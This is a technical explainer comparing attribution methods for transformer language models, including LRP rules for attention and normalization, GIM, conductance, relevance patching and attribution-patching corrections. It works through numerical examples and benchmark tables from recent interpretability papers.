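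$$a_i = \frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad s_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}},\qquad o = \sum_i s_i v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Each such calculation is called a head, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. Transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the activations at a position and divides by their standard deviation. A newer version, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

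LRP's rules for weighted sums divide relevance in proportion to each activation times its fixed weight. The attention products $q \cdot k_i$ and $s_i v_i$ have no fixed weight, because both factors depend on the input. Each score also affects every attention weight through the softmax, and each activation affects the divisor in a normalization.

### Products count their inputs twice

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an activation $X = 3$ feeds a query with weight 4 and a key with weight 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to $X$ is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$. Gradient times input is therefore 360, but setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by only 180.

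The overcount arises because $X$ gets credit for the whole product through the query and again through the key. Dividing the gradient by two at each product restores the correct total. Edin and colleagues do this where queries are multiplied by keys, where attention weights are multiplied by values, and at the products inside the feed-forward layers of newer models.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived the same correction as an LRP rule. They belong to the group that developed CRP. Take a product $f$ of $N$ factors. For each factor, the derivative times the factor is $f$, so a linear approximation gives the factors $Nf$ in total and leaves a constant of $-(N-1)f$. Sharing the constant equally gives each factor

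$$f - \frac{(N-1)f}{N} = \frac{f}{N}.$$

Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same answer, because the product is zero whenever any factor is missing, which makes the factors interchangeable.

Conductance agrees with the even split in this example. As $X$ grows from 0 to 3, the query and the key grow in proportion, so each receives 90. But if a bias held the key at 15 throughout, conductance would give the query all 180, while the even split would still give it 90. Edin and colleagues admit a related weakness, which arises because the activations entering an attention layer are sums of many components' outputs, and one component may affect the query much more than the key. Removing a component that supplies the whole query reduces the product from 180 to 0, a drop twice as large as the halved gradient predicts.

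### The divisor in a normalization

Scaling every activation that enters an RMSNorm by the same positive factor leaves its output almost unchanged. The derivative along that direction is therefore close to zero, and so is the sum of the gradient-times-activation scores. For example, if the two activations are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, the first normalized activation is $3/\sqrt{12.5} \approx 0.85$, but the scores meant to explain it sum to about zero.

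| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Frozen divisor | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Conductance from zero | 5.12 | −4.27 | 0.85 |
| Drop when set to zero | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |

In 2022 Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed treating the normalization divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Normalization then only rescales each activation, and relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derived this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. Expanding around the actual activations would assign more than 99% of the relevance to the constant term.

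Freezing the divisor ignores the fact that $x_2$ shrinks the first output by enlarging the divisor. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. When someone removes a component from a transformer, the next normalization amplifies everything that remains, which partly hides the effect of the removal. Edin and colleagues freeze the divisor on purpose, so that a component's score reflects its direct contribution before this compensation.

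Conductance conserves the total but gives scores several times larger than the output. The calculation in the table uses the small constant, $10^{-6}$, that software adds under the square root to prevent division by zero. The output rises almost to its final value very early on the path from zero and then stays there, but the integrals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ keep growing in opposite directions. A smaller constant would make both scores even larger. A zero reference is therefore a poor choice directly below a normalization.

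### Freezing the attention weights

Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights in the same way. With $s_i$ frozen, a head's output is a weighted sum of the values, so the existing rules apply. This method, CP-LRP, is stable and conserves relevance.

Freezing the attention weights leaves queries and keys with no relevance. Consider a head with scores $(3, 0)$ and values $(1, 0)$. Its output is 0.953, and freezing assigns all of it to the first value. But if the first score fell to zero, the head would attend equally to both positions and the output would drop to 0.5. A hidden neuron that only raises the first score therefore receives no relevance through this head, even though nearly half of the output depends on that score.

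### Passing relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP sends relevance to the queries and keys as well. It starts with the sum $o = \sum_i s_i v_i$ and gives each term its proportional share, then splits that share evenly between the attention weight and the value. For a full layer, let $A_{ji}$ be the attention weight from position $j$ to position $i$, and $V_{ip}$ the $p$-th number in the value at position $i$. If the output $O_{jp}$ has relevance $R_{jp}$, the attention weight gets

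$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{jp},$$

and the value gets the same terms summed over $j$ instead of $p$. Without the 2, each layer's products would double the total relevance.

The softmax needs a rule of its own. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial a_i} = s_i(1 - s_i),\qquad \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_i} = -s_j s_i \quad (j \ne i).$$

LRP multiplies each derivative by the score $a_i$ and by the relevance per unit of output, $R(s_j)/s_j$. Position $i$'s own weight then contributes $a_i(1 - s_i)R(s_i)$ to the score's relevance, and every other weight contributes $-a_i s_i R(s_j)$. Adding these up gives

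$$R(a_i) = a_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

A score gains relevance only if its attention weight has more than its proportional share of the relevance. Together, this rule and the two product splits carry relevance back to the queries and keys.

The rule does not pass on all the relevance, because the constant term of the linear approximation absorbs some. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ for each, so it behaves as if it had a bias. Earlier LRP variants enforced strict conservation, either by copying relevance from each weight to its score or by spreading the constant over the scores. Both methods can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step then divides by that zero. On a question about Mount Everest, such variants produced relevance values around $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between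 $-4$ and 4.

In the head with scores $(3, 0)$, AttnLRP assigns the first score a relevance of 0.068, far below the drop of 0.453 from resetting the score. The softmax is close to saturation, so its slope at the actual input is small.

### How well AttnLRP did in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on input tokens and image patches. They replaced the tokens or patches with a baseline value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. On a question-answering dataset, they checked whether the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer.

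| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, answer found | Flan-T5-XL, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

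AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column, but for different reasons in different models. In the image transformer, switching the linear layers from epsilon to gamma accounts for nearly all of the gain, and propagating relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping that step in this model when speed matters. Their largest gain was on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to choose between groups of neurons and multiplies activations inside its feed-forward layers. Flan-T5, which has only standard attention and feed-forward layers, gained 3 percentage points.

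The table covers tokens. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the method on hidden neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that was most active on texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that these neurons can affect the output, but it is weak evidence about the size of their scores, because amplifying a neuron far beyond its usual range can change the output even if the neuron contributed little before.

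### Two positions that cover for each other

Changing one attention score at a time can also miss its importance when two positions carry the same information. Edin and colleagues describe a head with attention weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and values $(1, 1, 0)$, whose output is 1. Lowering either of the first two scores alone moves attention to the other position, where the value is the same, so the output stays at 1. Lowering both moves attention to the third position and changes the output. They call this attention self-repair.

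The gradient vanishes for the same reason. From the softmax derivatives, the slope of the output with respect to score $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(v_j - v_k).$$

The output's slope with respect to the first score is zero, because the second position contributes nothing when $v_1 - v_2 = 0$ and the third has zero attention weight. The slope with respect to the attention weight $s_1$ is still 1. It becomes zero at the softmax because raising the first score takes weight from the second position, which has the same value.

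Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so this example uses scores of $(5, 5, 0)$. The weights are then $(0.498, 0.498, 0.003)$ and the output is 0.997. The slope of the output with respect to each of the first two scores is 0.0017. Setting one of these scores to zero lowers the output by 0.003, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.330, about a hundred times as much.

To count such cases in language models, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output and searched for groups whose members had nearly equal slopes. They found self-repair in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on their thresholds.

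### A higher temperature in the backward pass

Their remedy is part of Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that also freezes the divisor in normalizations and halves the gradient at products. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature $T$, dividing every score by $T$ before taking exponentials, and uses the flatter weights for the derivatives.

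With $T = 2$, the scores $(5, 5, 0)$ become $(2.5, 2.5, 0)$ and the weights become $(0.480, 0.480, 0.039)$. Because the third position, whose value differs from the other two, now has more weight, the slope for each of the first two scores rises from 0.0017 to 0.019. (The derivative of a softmax at temperature 2 also has a factor of one half, which would make the slope 0.0095.) Multiplying 0.019 by the score of 5 gives 0.095 for each position, or 0.19 together. This is less than the joint effect of 0.330, but closer to it than the 0.017 given by the ordinary gradient.

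Achtibat and colleagues had already suggested a higher temperature for the softmax that produces a classifier's final probabilities, where a very confident prediction stops relevance from flowing at all. Edin and colleagues chose their value of 2 by trial on one model and two datasets. They also note that estimating a joint effect is right only if the change under study would alter all the competing scores. They assume this is always true of a change in an early layer, and they call the assumption naive.

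The temperature seems to matter less than GIM's other two changes. Edin and colleagues tested this by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. On yes-or-no questions put to Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.09 without the halving, 0.37 without the frozen divisor, and 0.53 at the normal temperature. On Llama 3.2 3B, the temperature made no difference. GIM also did well at finding the important components of language models, but those results depend on all three changes together.

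### What conductance gives on this head

Conductance doesn't need a special temperature, because its path passes through states in which the softmax is less saturated. Suppose the values stay fixed and the scores rise in a straight line from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(5, 5, 0)$. The output starts at $2/3$, with equal attention on all three positions, and ends at 0.997. This rise of 0.330 is the joint effect of the first two scores, and by symmetry each gets half, 0.165. About 63% of the rise comes in the first quarter of the path.

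The midpoint of this path is $(2.5, 2.5, 0)$, the same scores that GIM uses at $T = 2$. Dividing scores by a temperature moves them back along the line towards zero, so for the softmax, GIM is a crude version of conductance that takes the slope at one point instead of many. This explains why GIM helps and why it underestimates the total here, since most of the change happens before the midpoint.

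A different path gives different attributions. If the first score rises to 5 before the second one moves, the first gets 0.327 and the second 0.003, and the opposite order swaps these values. The layers below a head can easily make the scores move unevenly like this. If the head already attends to the first two positions at the reference, neither score changes along the path, and both get zero.

Usually the values change along the path too. If the query, the keys and the values all grow in proportion from zero, each score rises with the square of the distance along the path, because it is a product. Conductance then gives most of the output to the values:

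| Method | Each of the first two values | Each of the first two scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (frozen weights) | 0.498 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.498 | 0.008 | 1.013 |
| AttnLRP | 0.249 | 0.004 | 0.507 |
| Conductance, all from zero | 0.426 | 0.072 | 0.997 |
| Drop when one is set to zero | 0.498 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

AttnLRP loses almost half of the relevance in this head. The product rule assigns half to the attention weights, and the softmax's constant term absorbs nearly all of that half. Each value therefore receives relevance equal to half the effect of removing it, while the attention scores still receive almost none. CP-LRP comes closer to the effects of single ablations, although by design it assigns no relevance to the attention scores.

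The division among individual scores is also partly arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the softmax unchanged, and a bias on the keys can do this because its product with the query is the same at every position. The scores are then $(0, 0, -5)$. AttnLRP then assigns its small amount of score relevance to the third position, which the head ignores, and conductance from zero scores assigns its 0.330 there too. For attention layers, comparing the hidden neurons that feed the queries and keys is safer than comparing the scores themselves.

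### DeepLIFT has no standard rule here

DeepLIFT seems to have no generally accepted rules for softmax and products. Its published rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, so applying it to a transformer requires choosing additional rules. Differentiating products as usual causes the overcounting that Ancona and colleagues found in gated networks.

For a product $xy$ with reference values $x'$ and $y'$, DeepLIFT's habit of averaging over both orders suggests a natural extension:

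$$C_x = (x - x')\,\frac{y + y'}{2},\qquad C_y = (y - y')\,\frac{x + x'}{2}.$$

These contributions always sum to $xy - x'y'$. With a zero reference, they reduce to AttnLRP's even split. If the key stays at 15, they correctly attribute the whole change to the query.

The softmax is harder because each attention weight depends on all the scores, so the Rescale rule can't simply be applied to each score and its own weight. In the head above, the third score is 0 at both the reference and the input, but its weight falls from $1/3$ to 0.003 because the other scores rise. The multiplier would be a nonzero change divided by zero. A usable rule has to attribute that change to the scores that caused it.

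Edin and colleagues included DeepLIFT in their token tests. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored between 0.31 and 0.54 on six datasets, about the same as integrated gradients, while AttnLRP scored between 0.60 and 0.72. There is no standard rule for applying DeepLIFT to transformers, so these scores are for one implementation, and another could do better or worse.

### Bracketing and single removals

The even split is the order-dependent rule mentioned earlier. For inputs of $(2, 3, 4)$, it gives scores of $(6, 6, 12)$ if the first two are multiplied first and $(12, 6, 6)$ if the last two are. Setting any one input to 0 takes the output from 24 to 0 in both cases, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect a difference in what the network computes.

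You and colleagues tested this in a small digit classifier that they trained with attention but no softmax. A program can compute the attention output as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ and get the same result. The even split gives the values half of the relevance in the first version and a quarter in the second. Across pixels, the AttnLRP scores from the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients agreed perfectly between versions but correlated at $-0.37$ with the effect of removing single pixels, so agreement between implementations does not guarantee accuracy.

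In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this regrouping. You et al. therefore used BERT, an older language model, to compare token scores with leave-one-out tests, which mask one token at a time. On sentences from film reviews, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the leave-one-out effects, and CP-LRP's had a correlation of 0.52. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. They attribute AttnLRP's weaker result to its linear approximation of the softmax, which can miss the large effect of removing one input when several scores are high and similar.

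On full-length reviews, though, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Tests that removed many tokens in order of relevance gave a mixed result as well:

| Scores used to order the tokens | Sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Each number is the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, so larger is better. Leave-one-out did worst in both columns, although it measures single removals exactly. Tokens in a long review often repeat the same opinion, so removing one changes little, just as lowering one score changes little in a self-repairing head. Poor agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a serious objection only if the goal is to predict the effect of single removals.

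To fix this, You and colleagues suggest treating a larger block of the attention layer as one operation, just as merging batch normalization with the neighbouring layer removes arbitrary differences in image networks. The three-number product would then be split into three equal shares of 8. They did not build or test such a rule for attention.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for transformers had assigned no relevance to this information. In older models, the input to the first layer is the sum of a token vector $E$ and a position vector $P$. If one number in that sum has $E = 3$, $P = 1$ and a relevance of 4, the proportional rule gives 3 to the token and 1 to the position. Keeping only the token's share loses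 1 of the 4 units of relevance, which breaks conservation.

Their fix treats each input as a pair of token and position, and gives the position its own score. They treat position vectors computed from fixed sine and cosine waves as if the model had learned them. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. In these models, the rule assigns the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. Each token's final score is the sum of its positive parts from the embedding and all the layers.

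On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, this raised a faithfulness score from 0.365 for AttnLRP to 0.377. Positional relevance alone reached 0.374, which suggests that it reflects more than word order, perhaps because the rotated queries and keys also contain the tokens' content. For predicting the next word, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, the new method scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779, but without the separate positive sums for each layer, the new method fell below AttnLRP, to 0.759.

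The fix for position vectors at the input does not change the relevance of hidden neurons, because the split between token and position happens below every hidden layer. But rotations act inside each attention layer, so any relevance that a rule assigns to the rotation instead of the queries and keys no longer reaches the neurons below.

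## Components of GPT-2: relevance patching against activation patching

To find out which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, researchers often run the model on two nearly identical prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. This is activation patching, a form of ablation in which the second prompt supplies the reference value. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $x'$ the patch prompt. Let $n(x)$ be the activation of a component, such as the output of one layer, and let $L$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as the difference between two logits. The component's effect is

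$$c(n) = L\big(x \text{ with } n \text{ set to } n(x')\big) - L(x),$$

averaged over many prompt pairs.

Every component needs its own forward pass, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, a shortcut due to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects from one gradient:

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

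This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula but replaced the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \rho(n).$$

Here $\rho$ is a unit's relevance divided by its activation. The method, relevance patching or RelP, costs the same as attribution patching.

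Like DeepLIFT, relevance patching multiplies a change in activation by a coefficient, $\rho$. But it computes $\rho$ from the original prompt alone, whereas DeepLIFT computes its multipliers from both the input and the reference. The relevance patching scores therefore need not add up to the change in output.

In a plain ReLU network, LRP-0 makes $\rho$ equal to the gradient, so the two shortcuts give identical scores. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, differs from such a network in its normalization layers and its activation function. Relevance patching treats the divisor in each normalization layer as a constant. The activation function is the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Relevance patching also treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant.

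Suppose a patch moves $z$ from $-1$ to 1, which raises the GELU's output by exactly 1. The slope at $-1$ is $-0.08$, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. Relevance patching uses $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$ as the slope and predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would predict the full rise of 1, because it computes the slope from the GELU's values at both $-1$ and 1.

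### Eight models name the indirect object

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both shortcuts on sentences such as "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna", the indirect object. They built 100 prompt pairs from templates. In each pair, the patch prompt swaps the roles of the two names. $L$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the patch prompt's answer.

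They scored the residual stream, the outputs of the attention layers, and the outputs of the feed-forward layers, or MLPs. The residual stream is the vector that runs through a transformer at each position and to which every layer adds its output. The table gives each shortcut's correlation with activation patching.

| Model | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Residual: gradient | Residual: RelP |
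|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
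| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Relevance patching improved greatly on attribution patching for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, its correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.956, while attribution patching had practically no correlation. For attention outputs, the gain in correlation was at most 0.032 in six of the eight models, and attribution patching did slightly better in GPT-2 Small. The implementation had no special rule for attention, so both methods passed through the softmax in the same way. Attribution patching was also already accurate for attention outputs, which left little room for improvement.

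Qwen2-7B is the largest model in the test, and approximating activation patching would save the most time there. Relevance patching again beat the gradient, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62 with the true effects, so they account for 30% to 39% of the variation in those effects.

The test also provides little evidence about single neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the numbers in a layer's output before comparing them, so a method could divide a layer's effect wrongly among its units and still correlate perfectly with activation patching.

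### Why the gradient fails at normalization and the first MLP

Nanda attributed the gradient's failure in the residual stream to the combination of large activations and normalization. The two-activation example from the attention section shows how this can happen. With activations of 3 and 4, RMSNorm turns the first into $3/\sqrt{12.5} = 0.85$. Now patch only the second activation and look at the change in the first output:

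| Patch to second activation | True change | Gradient's estimate | Frozen divisor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to −4 | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0 |

In the first row, the patch leaves the divisor unchanged, so freezing the divisor gives the exact answer. The gradient-based estimate is wrong because lowering the second activation from 4 initially shrinks the divisor, and the estimate extrapolates that shrinkage all the way to $-4$. In the second row, the patch does shrink the divisor, so the gradient-based estimate is close, while freezing the divisor leaves out the effect entirely.

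Two prompts that differ only in the roles of two names probably produce residual vectors of similar length, a case like the one in the first row. If so, the name swap suits relevance patching, which might perform worse in a test that set components to zero.

The first MLP is hard to estimate for a different reason. In GPT-2 Small it works as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, and later layers depend on its output much as they depend on the token itself. Patching it is therefore close to replacing the token, which is too large a change for a straight-line estimate. Bad estimates for one layer can sharply lower the correlation if that layer's scores are large, which may be why the gradient method's correlation was only 0.195 on GPT-2 Small's MLPs. Relevance patching's estimate for this layer was visibly closer to the true effect.

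### Sparse features and neurons in Pythia-70M

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared relevance patching with integrated gradients, a stronger baseline than the plain gradient. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. The task was to match a verb to its subject in phrases like "The athlete that the managers", where the model should give "like" a higher probability than "likes".

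They scored every feature on 300 examples, kept the features above a threshold as a circuit, and tested it on 100 new examples. If $L(C)$ is the result with only circuit $C$ active and everything else at its mean, $L(M)$ the full model's result and $L(\varnothing)$ the result with the whole model at its mean, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)},$$

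ideally 1. Circuit completeness is the same fraction for everything outside the circuit, ideally 0. The test skipped the first third of each circuit, because early components respond to particular words that may not recur in new examples.

With one backward pass, relevance patching found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. It did somewhat better than integrated gradients on neuron circuits, and on feature circuits that excluded the reconstruction errors of the attention and MLP autoencoders. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while recovering half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. However, removing the reconstruction errors of the residual-stream autoencoders severely disrupted the model, so the features alone leave out something the model's performance depends on.

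### How this integration differs from conductance

Instead of conductance, circuit research often uses the simpler variant mentioned earlier, an average gradient times the unit's total change. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, write it with $m$ evenly spaced inputs $x^{(k)}$ between the two prompts:

$$s_h = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

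Other versions move the hidden activations themselves, either a whole layer at a time or one component alone. The network from the DeepLIFT section shows how much this choice matters. It has $a = x$, $b = \max(0, 2x-1)$ and output $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and $x$ rises from 0 to 1:

| What moves | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, with conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The input, with average gradient times total change | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
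| Both hidden units, in a straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One hidden unit, with the other at its final value | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output changes by 1, so the second row breaks conservation. This happens because $b$ changes only in the second half of the path, and averaging over the whole path ignores that. The last row also breaks conservation, but for a good reason. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating along one component's own path gives exactly the effect of patching that component, and these effects need not sum to the total change in output.

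This exactness requires a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head directly would take 1,024 forward passes, so the approximation requires more computation than direct patching.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang propose a repair that needs no LRP rules. Write $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to that activation. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

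$$\hat c_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

Differentiating the scalar $\nabla L\cdot\delta$ gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. This takes another backward pass but doesn't require computing the whole Hessian.

The correction has to account for the whole network above the component. For MLP neurons in three models, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

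A second-order estimate can also overshoot. In the normalization example, where the second activation goes from 4 to $-4$ and the true change is 0, the correction moves the estimate from 1.09 to 2.09. Splitting the patch into five steps and recomputing slope and curvature at each brings it down to $-0.001$. Zhang and Wang saw the same pattern in real models. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

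| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |

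In GPT-2 Small, one attention head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A single correction raises its attribution patching rank to 12th.

The rows on facts are puzzling. Integrated gradients here follow each head's own path, so their error and that of the multi-step correction should both shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows. Yet both errors level off near 40% on Gemma, and on Pythia-410M the error is still 18.5% after 35 steps. Either the output changes too abruptly for that many steps to be enough, or the integrals and the patching experiment measure slightly different things.

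The basic correction needs two backward passes per head, so it would take 2,048 passes on Llama, again more than exact patching. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that handles all heads together, but a joint Hessian-vector product also includes interactions between heads. For example, if the output is $uv$, with $u = v = 1$ and patch values of 0, patching $u$ alone lowers the output by 1, as attribution patching correctly predicts. The batched correction changes that estimate to a drop of one half, $u$'s share of the joint effect.

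They suggest correcting only the heads that a reliability score flags. The score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. Computing it takes the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so flagging can save work only on the extra steps.

The study left out relevance patching because that method scores components of a different size. The study also concentrated on attention heads, while relevance patching improves results most on MLPs and the residual stream, so neither repair has been shown to be better than the other.

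### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares circuit-finding methods on the same test. Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The test keeps the top-ranked share, from 0.1% up to all of them, patches the rest, and measures faithfulness at each size. CPR is the area under the resulting curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do well, and CMD to explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

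Edin and colleagues tested GIM, their method with modified gradients, and Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching in their study of neuron circuits. Together the two papers give these results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the first six columns of figures are CMD scores:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Mean CMD | Mean CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
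| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| GIM | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.66 |
| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |

By CMD, relevance patching does better on average than integrated gradients and GIM but no better than plain attribution patching, which is disappointing after the jump from 0.006 to 0.956. The benchmark ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores when it computes CMD, so it may not capture the kind of accuracy that relevance patching adds.

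GIM clearly leads in CPR, but CPR has faults. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer, and this raises its CPR. GIM's score of 2.54 on the indirect-object task with Llama means that its circuits favored the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model does. *Matryoshka attribution* points out that even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows to include every component. Edin and colleagues object instead to CMD, because it penalizes a method for finding components with negative effects.

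The five-step second-order correction beat attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients, on both measures in five of six tests on smaller models. GIM's published CPR was higher than the correction's in five of those six tests and equal in the other, but GIM had much larger errors on individual heads. GIM changes the backward pass to estimate the effect of changing several things together, which makes it less accurate when heads are tested one at a time but seems to help it find circuits.

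*Matryoshka attribution* leads the benchmark, ahead of all these methods. It learns its scores by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, softly patches the components outside the top-ranked set, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. It scored a CPR of 5.6 on the official hidden test, against 1.95 for the runner-up, though a CPR that high again means the metric is rewarding circuits that overshoot the model.

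### When components can replace each other

A high correlation with activation patching is only as useful as activation patching itself, which changes one component at a time. Suppose a component $p = 1$ has a backup $b = \max(0,\, 0.9 - p)$, and the output is $p + b = 1$. Patching $p$ to zero switches on the backup, so the output falls only to 0.9. Activation patching therefore gives $p$ an effect of 0.1, although $p$ supplied the entire output. Attribution patching and relevance patching both give it 1, because the backup is off at the original input and neither method accounts for it switching on. In a correlation test, this difference would count as an error in those two methods.

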